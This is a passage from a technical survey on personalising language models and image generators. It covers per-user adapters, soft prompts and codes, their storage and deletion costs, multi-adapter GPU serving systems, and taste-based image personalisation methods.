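Cao and colleagues' method, TAP-PER, replaces the private adapter with a soft prompt of eight vectors for each user. It adds to these another eight vectors that depend on the current request. To compute them, a small network compares the request with every item in the user's history and gives item j a score s_j. Older items then lose some of their score:

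s_j − λ_t log(1 + time since item j) − λ_o log(1 + number of places back in the history).

Both λ_t and λ_o are learned during training. The system turns the scores into weights that add up to one, uses them to average the items' vectors, and passes the average through a second network to get the request's eight vectors. A shared LoRA, trained together with the soft prompts, strengthens their influence on the model.

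With Llama 3.1 8B, TAP-PER matched or beat OPPU, P2P and Per-Pcs on six LaMP tasks. It tagged 75.1 per cent of films correctly, compared with 67.9 per cent for the best version of OPPU. Removing the user's stored soft prompt lowered TAP-PER's accuracy to 65.7 per cent. On news headlines, the soft prompt added only 0.7 ROUGE-1 points.

### LINEUP: eight numbers per user

Sui and colleagues started by asking how much of a private adapter is really personal. They trained a separate LoRA for each user with OPPU. For each weight matrix, they then found the 32 output directions that best described the updates of one group of users. They used these directions to measure coverage for users outside the group,

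‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²,

where D is a user's update, the columns of Q are the 32 directions and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. On four LaMP tasks, the directions covered 54 to 68 per cent of the energy in the other users' updates, although they make up only 0.8 per cent of the 4,096 available. Random directions covered 0.8 per cent.

Most of this overlap appears even when the users are invented. The researchers shuffled the training examples among invented users and trained an adapter for each one. Directions from these adapters covered 38 to 54 per cent of the real users' updates. Only the remaining 14 to 21 percentage points of overlap are evidence that real users have something in common beyond the task.

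The coverage figures describe only the output side of each update, so they also don't show that eight numbers are enough for a user. Each user's update can still respond to different patterns in the input, and for a rank-8 LoRA, storing those patterns would take about half the original space.

Another test measured how useful each shared direction was for individual requests. On film tags and news categories, the directions that helped were more similar for two requests from the same user than for requests from different users. But differences between one user's requests still accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in usefulness on films and 61 per cent on news, so a system has to choose directions for each request as well as for each user.

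LINEUP does this in four steps:

1. The system averages the base model's input vectors for the words in the user's history and reduces the result to 256 numbers. It does the same for the current request.
2. A shared matrix turns the history's 256 numbers into a score for each of 32 factors. Each factor is a rank-4 LoRA on the query and value matrices of every layer. Depending on the task, the system keeps the 4 or 16 factors with the highest scores.
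3. The system adds scores based on the request, picks the best four factors and gives them weights w_k that add up to one. The update to each matrix is the sum of w_k B_k A_k over these four factors.
4. At one to three middle layers, a shared matrix V turns the user's eight-number code c_u into a correction, so the internal vector h becomes h + V c_u.

LINEUP first estimates the user's eight-number code from their history, then adjusts it with ten training steps on the user's own examples while keeping everything else fixed. The 32 factors contain most of LINEUP's 75.6 million shared parameters.

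The table compares LINEUP with other methods on Llama 2 7B. PerFit stores about 790,000 numbers per user, which shift the model's internal vectors.

| Task | Shared LoRA | One retrieved item | OPPU | PerFit | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (accuracy) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings (average error) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.152 |
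| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Researchers' titles (ROUGE-1) | 47.7 | 50.4 | 53.5 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 52.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 52.6 | 59.4 |

LINEUP also beat OPPU by 2.3 to 5.6 ROUGE-1 points on three longer writing tasks. The eight trained numbers contributed little to these results. On film tags, accuracy was 63.4 per cent without them, 63.9 with their initial values and 64.5 after training. Choosing factors at random instead of from the user's history reduced accuracy to 49.7 per cent. Most of the personalisation therefore seems to come from using the history to select shared factors.

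The results on headline writing are weaker evidence of personalisation. LINEUP scored 21.9 with one past headline and 22.2 with the full history, which averaged 270 headlines. OPPU scored 21.5 and 21.6 in the same two conditions. If the gain over the shared LoRA came from learning each journalist's style, 270 examples should have helped much more than one.

Because LINEUP has a large shared part, it saves storage only with enough users. On news categories, Sui and colleagues calculated that LINEUP needs less total storage than OPPU with 17 or more users, and less than PerFit with 95 or more. The test had 49 users, so PerFit needed less storage than LINEUP there. For 1,024 users, the totals would be 151 megabytes for LINEUP, 1.6 gigabytes for PerFit and 8.6 gigabytes for OPPU.

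### What the storage counts leave out

These totals cover only parameters, but several methods also need the user's history. TAP-PER caches a vector of 4,096 numbers for every past item. The cache takes 0.8 megabytes for 100 items and 8.2 megabytes for 1,000, which is almost as much as a rank-8 LoRA. Cao and colleagues claim that TAP-PER stores 130 times fewer parameters per user than OPPU, but this comparison excludes the cache, which they report separately. For a million users with 1,000 items each, the soft prompts would take 66 gigabytes and the caches 8.2 terabytes. Quantising the vectors or dropping old ones would shrink the caches, but the researchers haven't tested how that affects quality.

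LINEUP's figure of 16 bytes per user excludes the 256 numbers that describe each user's history. These numbers add 512 bytes per user, which raises per-user storage for a million users from 16 to about 530 megabytes in total. That is still small, and the break-even points remain 17 and 95 users. Because the numbers come from an average over past items, the system can add a new item without rereading the old ones.

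Retraining the eight-number code requires the user's examples. Five hundred texts of 200 words take about half a megabyte, some 30,000 times as much as the code. A service that already keeps chat histories needs no extra storage, but one that deletes them can't retrain the code later.

Shared parameters can also take more storage as the number of tasks grows. Sui and colleagues trained a separate version of LINEUP for each task, so a service covering all six tasks would store about 0.9 gigabytes of shared parameters, plus six codes for each user.

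### Users who do not fit the shared space

A shared space for adapters can miss rare tastes, just as PReF's base functions can. Suppose 99 users' adapters all change the model in one direction and the hundredth user's adapter changes it by the same amount in another. A shared space with only one direction will match the majority's direction, losing everything the hundredth user's adapter had learned but only 1 per cent of the total energy.

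SALT had a similar result on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. It scored 31.4 per cent at rank 2, compared with 36.8 per cent for an ordinary rank-2 LoRA. The researchers think the centroid had learned to write answers directly and the small residual could not override this.

SALT includes a check for data that fits no centroid. It runs 100 of the user's examples through the model with each centroid and measures how far the centroid moves the model's final internal vector. If this distance is more than two standard deviations from its usual value for every centroid, the user gets an ordinary LoRA. The check correctly rejected German and Spanish text but sent AQuA to the mathematics centroid. Such a check could also miss someone who writes about ordinary subjects in an unusual style.

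A more direct test is to compare the shared method with a private LoRA on held-out texts, but doing this for every user would mean training all the private adapters the method is meant to avoid. A developer can instead test a sample that includes unusual users, and offer a private LoRA to people whose results are poor. If 1 per cent of a million users needed a rank-8 LoRA, their adapters would take only 84 gigabytes.

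### Adding and deleting users

The work needed when someone joins or leaves depends on whether that person's data shaped anything that other users share.

| Method | Adding a user | Deleting a user |
|---|---|---|
| Private LoRA | Train the adapter | Delete the adapter |
| Compress then Serve | Train an adapter, then fit its core or recompute U and V | Delete the core and recompute U and V |
| Per-Pcs | Choose parts from the pool | Delete the list or adapter, and replace any parts the user supplied |
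| SALT | Train a small residual | Delete the residual |
| TAP-PER | Use the history at once and train the soft prompt later | Delete the soft prompt and cached vectors |
| LINEUP | Encode the history and run ten training steps | Delete the code and history encoding |

Compress then Serve is most awkward when users come and go. SALT (Li et al.) objects that each change requires the provider to recompute the shared matrices, U and V. A provider can avoid this for a new user by keeping U and V fixed and calculating the core as UᵀB_iA_iV. This is quick, but the result may be poor if the new adapter differs from the old ones. Recomputing U and V slightly changes every user's model, so the provider has to test existing users' models again.

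Adapters are easier to maintain when they are compressed separately. Li and Voigt needed about 4.5 seconds to decompose all 85 adapters on one data-centre GPU. At that rate, a million similar adapters would take roughly 15 hours. If each user has a fixed budget, adding a user requires only one more decomposition. If all users share one budget, reallocating it after someone joins can remove directions from other users' adapters.

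Deleting a user's small code does not remove everything learned from that user if their data also helped train the shared parameters. Retraining LINEUP's factors or PLUME's shared LoRA after every deletion request would take a lot of computation, and other users' existing codes might not work with the retrained parameters. SALT avoids this problem by training its centroids only on public data. A developer who needs personal data to train the shared parameters can get it from a separate group of volunteers, so that most users' deletion requests affect only their own files.

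## Running many variants on shared hardware

A million rank-8 adapters fit on one large disk, but each adapter must be loaded into the memory of the graphics chip (GPU) that runs the model before it can be used. A GPU has tens of gigabytes of memory, and a base model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. A service with many users therefore has to move adapters in and out of GPU memory while the same GPU generates responses for other users.

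### The path of one request

Suppose Ana asks for a draft email. Her request goes through five steps:

1. A router looks up Ana in a catalogue, finds the current version of her adapter and picks a server that runs the matching base model.
2. If the server doesn't have the adapter, it fetches the file from shared storage into host memory, the ordinary memory attached to its processor.
3. The server copies the adapter from host memory to GPU memory.
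4. The request joins a batch, the group of requests the GPU is working on. The GPU reads Ana's whole prompt in one pass, then writes one token per step for every request in the batch.
5. At each adapted weight matrix, the GPU computes the base model's part for the whole batch at once and adds each user's private part.

*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that the copy in step 3 takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to write one token. The copy can therefore finish while the GPU writes the next token for everyone else. Step 2 can take hundreds of times longer than the copy, and a request that has to wait for it is called a cold start.

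### Why merged adapters cannot share a batch

Merging replaces W with W + BA once, before any requests arrive. The merged model runs as fast as the base model, which makes merging ideal for a single user. But Ana's merged weights are wrong for Ben, so their requests can no longer share a batch.

Batching requests saves time because the GPU has to read all the model's weights at every step, however many requests it is serving. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a step took 11 milliseconds for one short request and 13 for a batch of 32. With 32 merged models, the GPU would need 32 separate steps, or 352 milliseconds, even if switching between models took no time. Keeping all 32 copies in memory would take 448 gigabytes.

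Serving systems instead keep the adapter separate and compute

Wx + B_u(A_u x),

where x is the input for user u's token. The first term uses the same weights for everyone. At rank 8, the private term needs only one multiplication for every 256 in the shared term.

### Grouped kernels and paged memory

The private terms are so small that launching a separate GPU program, or kernel, for each user would leave most of the chip idle. Punica sorts the batch so that requests for the same adapter are adjacent. One kernel launch then multiplies each group's inputs by that group's A, reducing each input from 4,096 numbers to r, and a second launch multiplies the results by the group's B. Chen and colleagues found that batches using many adapters ran at almost the same speed as batches using one.

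With personal adapters, nearly every request uses a different adapter, so the GPU reads a whole adapter to process one token. For 32 users, rank-8 adapters add about 0.3 gigabytes to the 14 gigabytes of base model weights the GPU reads anyway. Rank-64 adapters on all seven matrices in each layer take about 320 megabytes each and would add about 10 gigabytes.

Adapters also take up memory that ongoing conversations need. For each token so far in a conversation, the model stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token. Storing and removing caches and adapters of different sizes leaves gaps in memory that are too small to reuse.

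*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) removed most of these gaps by dividing free memory into pages that each hold one vector. In each layer, a conversation of S tokens uses S pages for its keys and S for its values, and a LoRA matrix of rank R uses R pages. A rank-8 adapter on two matrices per layer takes 1,024 pages, the same as 16 tokens of conversation. S-LoRA keeps every adapter in host memory and checks the queue of waiting requests so it can start copying the next batch's adapters early.

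The table shows requests per second for Llama 7B with rank-8 adapters on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

| Adapters | S-LoRA | A merged copy for each adapter | One adapter at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

S-LoRA slows down very little as adapters are added, because the number in each batch stays about the same and the rest are stored in host memory. Host memory therefore limits how many adapters a server can hold. The largest server in the tests had 670 gigabytes, enough for about 80,000 rank-8 adapters.

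Later systems mostly try to hide the time spent loading adapters or avoid loading them. Toppings starts processing the prompt on the CPU while the adapter loads onto the GPU, and Chameleon caches adapters in GPU memory. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, November 2026), a review of 62 systems, reports that common engines still rely on the 2023 ideas. For example, vLLM uses kernels derived from Punica's and drops the adapter that has gone unused longest.

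An inference engine can normally process a shared system prompt once and reuse its KV cache for every user. With private adapters, keys and values computed for one user are wrong for another, so the GPU must process the same prompt again for each user. Kliukovkin found nine systems that address this problem, but all except one either approximate the cache or require specially trained adapters. Activated LoRA, one of the nine, leaves the base model unchanged up to a chosen point in the prompt, so everything before that point can use the shared cache.

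### Dividing the memory of one GPU

On a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, the base model uses 14 and temporary working data might use 4, which leaves 30 for adapters and conversations. A conversation of 1,500 tokens takes about 0.79 gigabytes.

| Adapters on the GPU | Space for adapters | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38 |
| 40 of rank 8 | 0.3 GB | 37 |
| 1,000 of rank 8 | 8.4 GB | 27 |
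| 40 of rank 64, all matrices | 12.8 GB | 21 |
| 80 of rank 64, all matrices | 25.6 GB | 5 |

Small adapters take up so little memory that the operator can keep them on the GPU even while their users are away. With large adapters, the operator soon has to choose between keeping idle ones loaded and leaving room for active conversations. Many newer models make this choice harder because they need less cache per token, so each adapter displaces more conversations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, needs only about a quarter as much cache per token as some older models of similar size.

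The rank-8 adapter in this example is also smaller than most. Kliukovkin examined 7,051 public adapters and found that their median rank was 16 and that three-quarters of them changed all seven matrices. For a model with 8 billion weights, the median adapter would take about 80 megabytes of GPU memory.

Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Scute*, measured a similar trade-off on a 48-gigabyte GPU with Llama 3.1 8B. Their engine runs several kinds of adapter that standard engines reject, including VeRA, which keeps only scaling factors for each user, and (IA)³, which rescales some of the model's internal values. These adapters take a few megabytes each, and the GPU could hold 1,024 of them with room for 98,000 tokens of conversation. Converting them to rank-64 LoRAs, which a standard engine accepts, increased their size to as much as 340 megabytes each. The GPU then held 64 adapters and 28,000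 tokens.

### How swapping makes throughput collapse

In the load test, Walker and Baraniuk kept only 64 of the 1,024 small adapters on the GPU and the rest in host memory. The standard engine kept 48 converted adapters on the GPU and 256 more in host memory, and had to read the others from storage. The target was a first token within one second and each later token within a tenth of a second. At 8 requests per second, Scute met this target for 82 per cent of requests and the standard engine for 9 per cent. The standard engine also produced half as many tokens, and its users waited 65 times as long on average for the first one.

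The users in this test took turns, so by the time a user came back, many other users' adapters had needed the same space on the GPU. Scute did well because its adapters were small enough to copy to the GPU again each time. The adapters had artificial weights, which hardly matters for speed, but the test provides little evidence of whether such small adapters can capture personal taste.

A simple limit shows why slow loading is so damaging. Let s be the number of requests per second that the GPU could complete if every adapter were already loaded. Let m be the share of requests whose adapter is missing and t the time to load one. If the engine loads adapters one after another, its throughput is at most

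min(s, 1/(m × t)).

A GPU that writes 40 responses at once, each with 200 tokens at 30 milliseconds per token, completes 6.7 requests per second. If loading a variant takes 1.4 seconds, the GPU can just maintain that rate when 10 per cent of requests need a variant that isn't already loaded. Throughput falls to 1.4 requests per second if half of requests need loading, and to 0.7 if all do, which leaves the GPU idle about 90 per cent of the time. If two requests arrive per second and all need loading, 77 people are waiting after one minute, and the last of them will wait almost two minutes.

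### A million adapters in the catalogue, 64 in a batch

The 1.4-second figure comes from a system that Mind Lab described in *MinT* (2026). The system keeps the base model loaded on the GPUs and moves only adapters between training, testing and release. A trainer loads one adapter with its training state, updates it and saves a fixed copy, called a revision. Tests and live requests use the same revision, so a test score applies to the exact weights users get. The operator can undo a release by going back to an earlier revision.

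Moving only the adapter instead of the whole merged model helps most when the adapter is small compared with the model. For a model with 4 billion weights, the trainer sent about 250 megabytes instead of 8 gigabytes, and the handover was 18 times faster. For a model with 30 billion weights, it was about three times faster.

Mind Lab also found that the number of arrays in an adapter can affect loading time more than the adapter's size does. The 30-billion-weight model is a mixture of experts, meaning its layers contain many small networks and each token uses only a few of them. A rank-1 adapter for it had 37,248 arrays, most of them tiny. Packing them into 672 arrays reduced the file only from 111 to 106 megabytes, but it made loading into the engine 8.5 to 8.7 times faster, taking about 0.16 seconds. That time excludes fetching the file and waiting in the queue.

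Mind Lab built a catalogue of a million of these adapters, but only a tiny fraction of them can be active at once.

| Where the adapters are | Largest number tested |
|---|---|
| Catalogue in shared storage | 1,000,000 |
| Host memory of one engine with four GPUs | 550 |
| One GPU batch | 64 |

The full catalogue of adapters, at 106 megabytes each, takes about 106 terabytes. Response times depend on how many different adapters people request in a short period. With 64 adapters, 95 per cent of requests finished within 1.4 seconds. That time rose to 5.7 seconds with 128 adapters, 18 seconds with 256 and 67 seconds with 1,024. Even with 64 adapters already loaded, the engine began to miss its five-second target for producing the first token when the load reached somewhere between 2 and 4 requests per second.

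Releasing new adapters can also slow down existing users. When Mind Lab released 32 adapters at once and loaded each on its first request, 5 per cent of existing users' requests waited 24 seconds or more for the first token. Loading the adapters in the background before release lowered that threshold to 9.6 seconds, but the loading took nearly seven minutes. Loading up to four at a time saved less than a minute and raised the threshold to 29 seconds.

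### Mixed ranks and uneven popularity

Adapters of different ranks slow each other down when they share a batch, because the kernels set their working size by the highest rank present. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that, among rank-8 requests, the slowest 5 per cent of waits for a first token were 84 per cent longer when the server also handled rank-128 requests.

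LoRAServe predicts the demand for each adapter and tries to put adapters of similar rank on the same servers without overloading any of them. It updates the placement as demand changes, and a server that lacks an adapter copies it from another server over a fast network. LoRAServe handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA with randomly placed adapters, but at most 20 per cent more than Toppings, which also balances load between servers. A developer of personal adapters can avoid most of the problem by giving every user's adapter the same rank.

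An adapter's popularity is harder to control. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a company with more than a thousand adapters for its products and customers. For one model in one region, the five most popular adapters received over 70 per cent of requests. A server can keep those five loaded, or even merge each into its own copy of the model, but no individual user's adapter receives that much traffic.

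### Why personal adapters are hard to cache

A cache works when a few items account for most requests. If a million users are equally likely to send the next message, an engine that holds 550 adapters has the right one 0.055 per cent of the time. A better rule for choosing which adapters to keep can't help much, because no adapter is much more likely to be needed than the rest.

People tend to send several messages in one sitting, though. If a typical session has eight messages and the adapter stays loaded throughout, only one request in eight has to load it. In the earlier example, that would allow 5.7 requests per second, slightly below the GPU's limit of 6.7. The router must then keep sending each user to the same server, which can cause requests to fail under heavy load. In a stress test by Mind Lab, almost half the requests failed when each adapter was permanently assigned to one of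 two servers.

A developer can also start loading the adapter when the user opens the app, before they send a request. If the adapter still isn't ready, the shared model can write the first reply with a text profile in its prompt. The style may then change at the second reply, and the GPU has to process the conversation again with the adapter.

A cache miss causes less delay when the per-user state is smaller. SALT, by Li and colleagues, adds a small private correction to a shared adapter, so the engine can keep the large shared part on the GPU and swap only the correction. Soft prompts and short codes load even faster, but a method that also needs the user's history has to load that too.

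### Running the model on the user's own device

A phone with one owner avoids most of these problems. It can keep the owner's adapter loaded or merge it into the model, since no one else shares the batch. The adapter and the user history it is based on can also stay on the phone, and the phone may even generate the adapter.

The main drawback of running the model on a phone is that it must be smaller and slower. A model with 1 billion weights takes 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A phone that reads 50 gigabytes per second from memory can generate at most 25 tokens per second, because it has to read all the weights for each token. A server can run a much larger model and use each reading of the weights for dozens of users at once. A phone therefore suits short, frequent tasks such as replying to messages, and harder requests may still need a server.

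A household or office device with several users has the same swapping problem on weaker hardware. EdgeLoRA, a 2025 system for such devices, also chooses an adapter for each request, so the request doesn't have to specify one. Kliukovkin lists EdgeLoRA as using 50 adapters in its main experiment and 1,000 in its largest. Only four of the 62 systems in the review run on local devices.

### How realistic the tests are

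Most published tests are very different from a service with a personal adapter for every user. Kliukovkin found adapter counts for 47 systems, and the median main experiment used 20. Ten systems were tested with 1,000 or more adapters at least once, often using random weights or copies of a few trained adapters. In a typical example, *LoRazor* (November 2026) made 128 adapters by copying trained ones and sent about 80 per cent of the requests to 24 of them.

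Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that identifies the adapter used for each request. More than half of the systems were tested with invented arrival times and adapter popularity in at least one experiment. Others were tested on relabelled records from unrelated services, for example by treating each model on Chatbot Arena as an adapter. Even the company data used in LoRAServe's main test came from five adapters, which the researchers split into 50 to 200.

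In these workloads, a few adapters usually get most of the traffic, which makes caching look easier than it would be with personal adapters. Scute's test, in which users took turns, makes caching look harder than it would be in practice, because real users return within a session. Speed-ups from different papers are also hard to compare. The review found 27 papers that used "vLLM" as a baseline, but they used the name for at least five different setups, from the engine's own adapter support to a separate merged model for each adapter.

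A service that already has chat logs can run a better test than any of these by treating each user as an adapter, replaying the requests with their original timing, and counting how many would have needed a cold start. Before training any adapters, the developer can use this count to work out how much memory and loading capacity the service would need.

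## Personalising image generators

"Personalising" an image generator can mean teaching it a particular subject, such as the user's dog, so that it can draw that dog on a beach or in a spacesuit. It can also mean fitting pictures of any subject to the user's taste. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, point out that the best-known methods personalise what a picture contains and ignore how much the user likes it. Photographs of a dog show the model exactly what to reproduce, but a developer has to estimate taste from choices, ratings or comments, as with text.

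Most of the generators below are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, often about 30, guided by vectors that a text encoder computes from the prompt. To train one, developers add random noise ε to an image and have the network predict that noise. Training minimises

‖ε − ε̂(noisy image, step, prompt)‖²,

where ε̂ is the network's prediction.

### Teaching a model one subject

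*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion, which keeps the model fixed and learns one new "word". The user supplies three to five pictures of, say, a toy. The system puts an invented word S* into prompts such as "A photo of S*" and adjusts that word's vector to minimise the loss on the pictures. The user can then ask for an oil painting of S*. In language-model terms, the learned word is a soft prompt one vector long.

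*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) also needs three to five pictures, but it trains all the weights of the image network. For a user's dog, it labels the pictures "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. After this training, the model may draw the user's dog when asked for any dog, and it may draw that dog only in the poses from the photographs. To prevent both problems, DreamBooth first has the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs, then adds the loss on these to the loss on the user's pictures during training. Human judges found DreamBooth's pictures the better likeness in 68 per cent of comparisons with Textual Inversion, and Textual Inversion's in 22 per cent.

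*HyperDreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2023) personalises an image generator to a person's face from a single photograph. It starts from a rank-1 LoRA and writes each of its matrices as the product of a frozen random matrix and a small trained one, much as VeRA does for language models. That leaves about 30,000 numbers per person. A hypernetwork trained on 15,000 people's faces predicts these numbers from the photograph. The prediction gets features such as hair colour right but misses fine detail, so the system then trains for another 40 steps.

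| Method | What it trains | Pictures | Steps | Stored per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | One word vector | 3–5 | 5,000 | About 3 kilobytes |
| DreamBooth | The whole image network | 3–5 | 1,000 (5 minutes) | Over 1 gigabyte |
| DreamBooth with a rank-1 LoRA | 386,000 numbers | 3–5 | 1,000 | 1.6 megabytes |
| HyperDreamBooth | 30,000 predicted numbers, then a short LoRA training | 1 | 40 (20 seconds) | 120 kilobytes before the last training |

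The sizes are for early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. HyperDreamBooth's final round of training uses a LoRA of rank 2 or more, which would take at least 3 megabytes, so the 120-kilobyte file probably doesn't give the best likeness.

Even with a hypernetwork, fine-tuning is hard to avoid altogether. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (2025) reports that an earlier hypernetwork scored 0.495 for likeness on animal faces without fine-tuning and 0.664 after about 20 seconds of it. A DreamBooth LoRA scored 0.560 after about 180 seconds.

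LoRAs are now common in commercial image services. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 24 days of records from Alibaba's service in late 2024. The service used 874 LoRAs, and at least one was loaded in 22 per cent of the processing records. The most popular 5 per cent of LoRAs accounted for over half of all uses, while the median LoRA appeared only five times. Because the records are anonymised, nobody can tell how many of these LoRAs were made for one person's subject. The popular ones are more likely to be shared styles or characters.

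Other systems skip training for each subject and take a reference picture along with the prompt. Abdal, Burgess and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, describe several such methods, including IP-Adapter, and note that users often have to choose the reference carefully. General-purpose generators such as Google's Nano Banana also accept reference pictures. A developer who needs a particular subject should probably try a reference picture first and train a LoRA only if the likeness is too poor.

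### Why feedback on images is cheap

A person can compare two pictures in perhaps five seconds, while reading two 300-word answers at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes. At those rates, 200 comparisons take about 17 minutes with images and more than eight hours with text.

With a hundred or more comparisons per user, a system can fit dozens of preference weights instead of a handful. The choice of questions also matters less, although methods such as ED-PBRL and UserAlign can still help at the start.

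But quick judgements are noisy. Maerten and colleagues had people rate pictures on a continuous slider, so two pictures that someone liked equally almost never got the same score. When the researchers ignored pairs with nearly equal ratings, their model ranked nearly 80 per cent of pairs correctly, up from 66 per cent.

### From comments to attributes

A user who loves cool colours but hates pixel art cannot express both preferences by voting on a picture that combines them. *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) therefore asks each user once to comment freely on 8 to 20 pictures. A vision-language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colors", drawn mostly from about 500 that the researchers had compiled. They trained this model on 5,000 simulated users, whose comments GPT-4 wrote.

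To generate a picture, ViPer shifts the vectors E(prompt) that the text encoder produces:

E(prompt) + β × (E(liked) − E(disliked)).

It also applies the contrast between liked and disliked attributes at every denoising step. The user sets β with a slider, where 0 gives an ordinary picture and 1 gives strong personalisation. The generator's weights stay fixed, and the system needs to store only the lists for each user.

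### A user representation from a multimodal model

*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a user's taste with two vectors instead of words. Both come from a multimodal language model trained to predict, from pictures a user had liked and disliked, whether the user would like another. One vector comes from the top layers, which best separated a user's likes from dislikes, and the other from the middle layers, which best identified the user. The middle layers identified the right person out of 300 about 20 times as often as chance, but still only about 6 per cent of the time.

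A third vector encodes one picture the user liked. PrefGen feeds all three vectors to the generator through an extra attention branch, so the output depends on both the prompt and the user. The vectors from the language model do not resemble the text vectors that the generator was trained to use, so training moves the top-layer vectors, as a group, towards the distribution of text vectors. Matching each vector to its own text description often made training collapse when data was limited.

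Most of the training data came from 50,153 users simulated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with nearly a million pictures. The data also included real users' choices from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of comparisons between generated images.

### A predictor trained on many people's ratings

PAMELA, from Maerten and colleagues, consists of a dataset of real people's ratings and a model that predicts ratings. About 200 participants gave some 70,000 ratings to 5,077 pictures made by two recent generators. Each participant rated 365 pictures on average, and 15 people rated each picture, so the data show directly where tastes differ. The predictor estimates a person's rating from the picture, its prompt, a description of its style and content, the person's demographics and a vector learned for that person.

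A new user has no learned vector, so the system blends those of similar users. It averages the image vectors of 15 pictures the new user has rated, giving higher-rated pictures more weight, and picks the five training users with the most similar averages. This worked poorly on pairs that users disagreed about, where the predictor was right 55 per cent of the time for new users, compared with 61 per cent for training users and 50 per cent for guessing. In another test, removing the user vector raised accuracy for new users from 70.6 to 71.9 per cent, so for them a blended vector may be worse than none.

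To steer a generator, a language model writes 20 variations of the prompt, the generator makes a picture from each, and the predictor picks the best as the basis for the next round. A single request can take up to five rounds, or 100 pictures.

### Fifty weights and a better starting noise

PAT, from Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, applies reward factorisation to images. A vision-language model labelled 50,000 pictures with ViPer's attributes, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, reduced these labels to 50 dimensions. A small evaluator network learned to score any picture on all 50. User u's reward for picture x is

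r_u(x) = (G + b_u) · s(x),

where s(x) holds the 50 scores, G holds weights shared by everyone, and b_u holds the user's own deviations. A penalty on b_u keeps users with few comparisons close to the average taste. The fit uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as PReF.

PAT predicted 77.1 per cent of held-out choices by 631 Pick-a-Pic users, most of whom had more than 60 comparisons for training. The figure was 69.5 per cent when everyone shared the same weights. The gain of nearly eight points is much larger than the one or two points typical for text on PRISM. More answers per user and wider differences in visual taste could both explain it. The test may also have been too easy, because the winning picture on the Pick-a-Pic site stays on screen for the next comparison, so the same picture could appear in a user's training and test pairs.

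PAT then searches for a starting noise that leads to a picture with a high reward. Its version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 adds no randomness after the start, so the prompt and the starting noise z completely determine the picture M(z). The system repeatedly updates

z ← z + η ∇r_u(M(z)),

where η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to z. Each of the 30 updates generates a complete picture and passes the gradient back through every denoising step. A personalised picture therefore takes more than 30 times the computation of an ordinary one.

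### Which pictures people preferred

| Method | Judges | Compared with | Personalised picture preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViPer | 20 users | Seven unpersonalised pictures | 86.1% (chance 12.5%) |
| ViPer | 20 users | Seven pictures made for other users | 65.4% (chance 12.5%) |
| PrefGen | 15 design experts | Each earlier method in turn | Over 63% |
| PAMELA | 6 users | The unpersonalised picture | 57% |
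| PAMELA | 6 users | A picture made for another user | 54% |
| PAT | GPT-5.5 | The unpersonalised picture | 63.0% |

The PAMELA figures were converted from the study's Elo scores, which put Bradley–Terry rewards on the scale used in chess. Only ViPer and PAMELA have results from the users themselves. PrefGen's experts judged on behalf of other people. For PAT, GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user from ten past choices and used it to judge the pictures. PAT's pictures lost to the unpersonalised ones less often than did pictures made with a written profile in the prompt, which won 55.7 per cent of comparisons.

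Users preferred their own pictures to those made for other users by a far larger margin with ViPer than with PAMELA. ViPer's users picked their own picture from a set of eight 65.4 per cent of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to preferring it to a single alternative about 93 per cent of the time. ViPer applies obvious styles that its users have just described, which makes their own pictures easy to recognise. Someone who has recently written that they love pastels may also pick the pastel picture to be consistent. PAMELA mostly changes subtler things such as lighting and camera angle, and its users never stated what they wanted.

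### Midjourney's taste profiles

Midjourney, a commercial image service, builds taste profiles from users' ratings. The first version required at least 200 ratings or likes, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. The company reasoned that prompts leave much undefined and that the model had been filling the gaps with the community's average taste. *Profiles and Moodboards*, a later Midjourney announcement, gives a lower minimum of 40 ratings. It describes a profile as fairly stable by 200 ratings and further improved at 2,000, but includes no test results to support these figures. At five seconds per rating, 40 ratings would take about three minutes, 200 about 17 minutes and 2,000 nearly three hours.

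Midjourney's *Personalization* explains that users originally ranked pairs of pictures and could borrow someone else's profile by adding that person's code to a prompt. *Personalization and Web Updates* introduced a list of pictures to scroll through and click, which the company considers faster and more accurate. The company also mentions that one-on-one comparisons could make users anxious.

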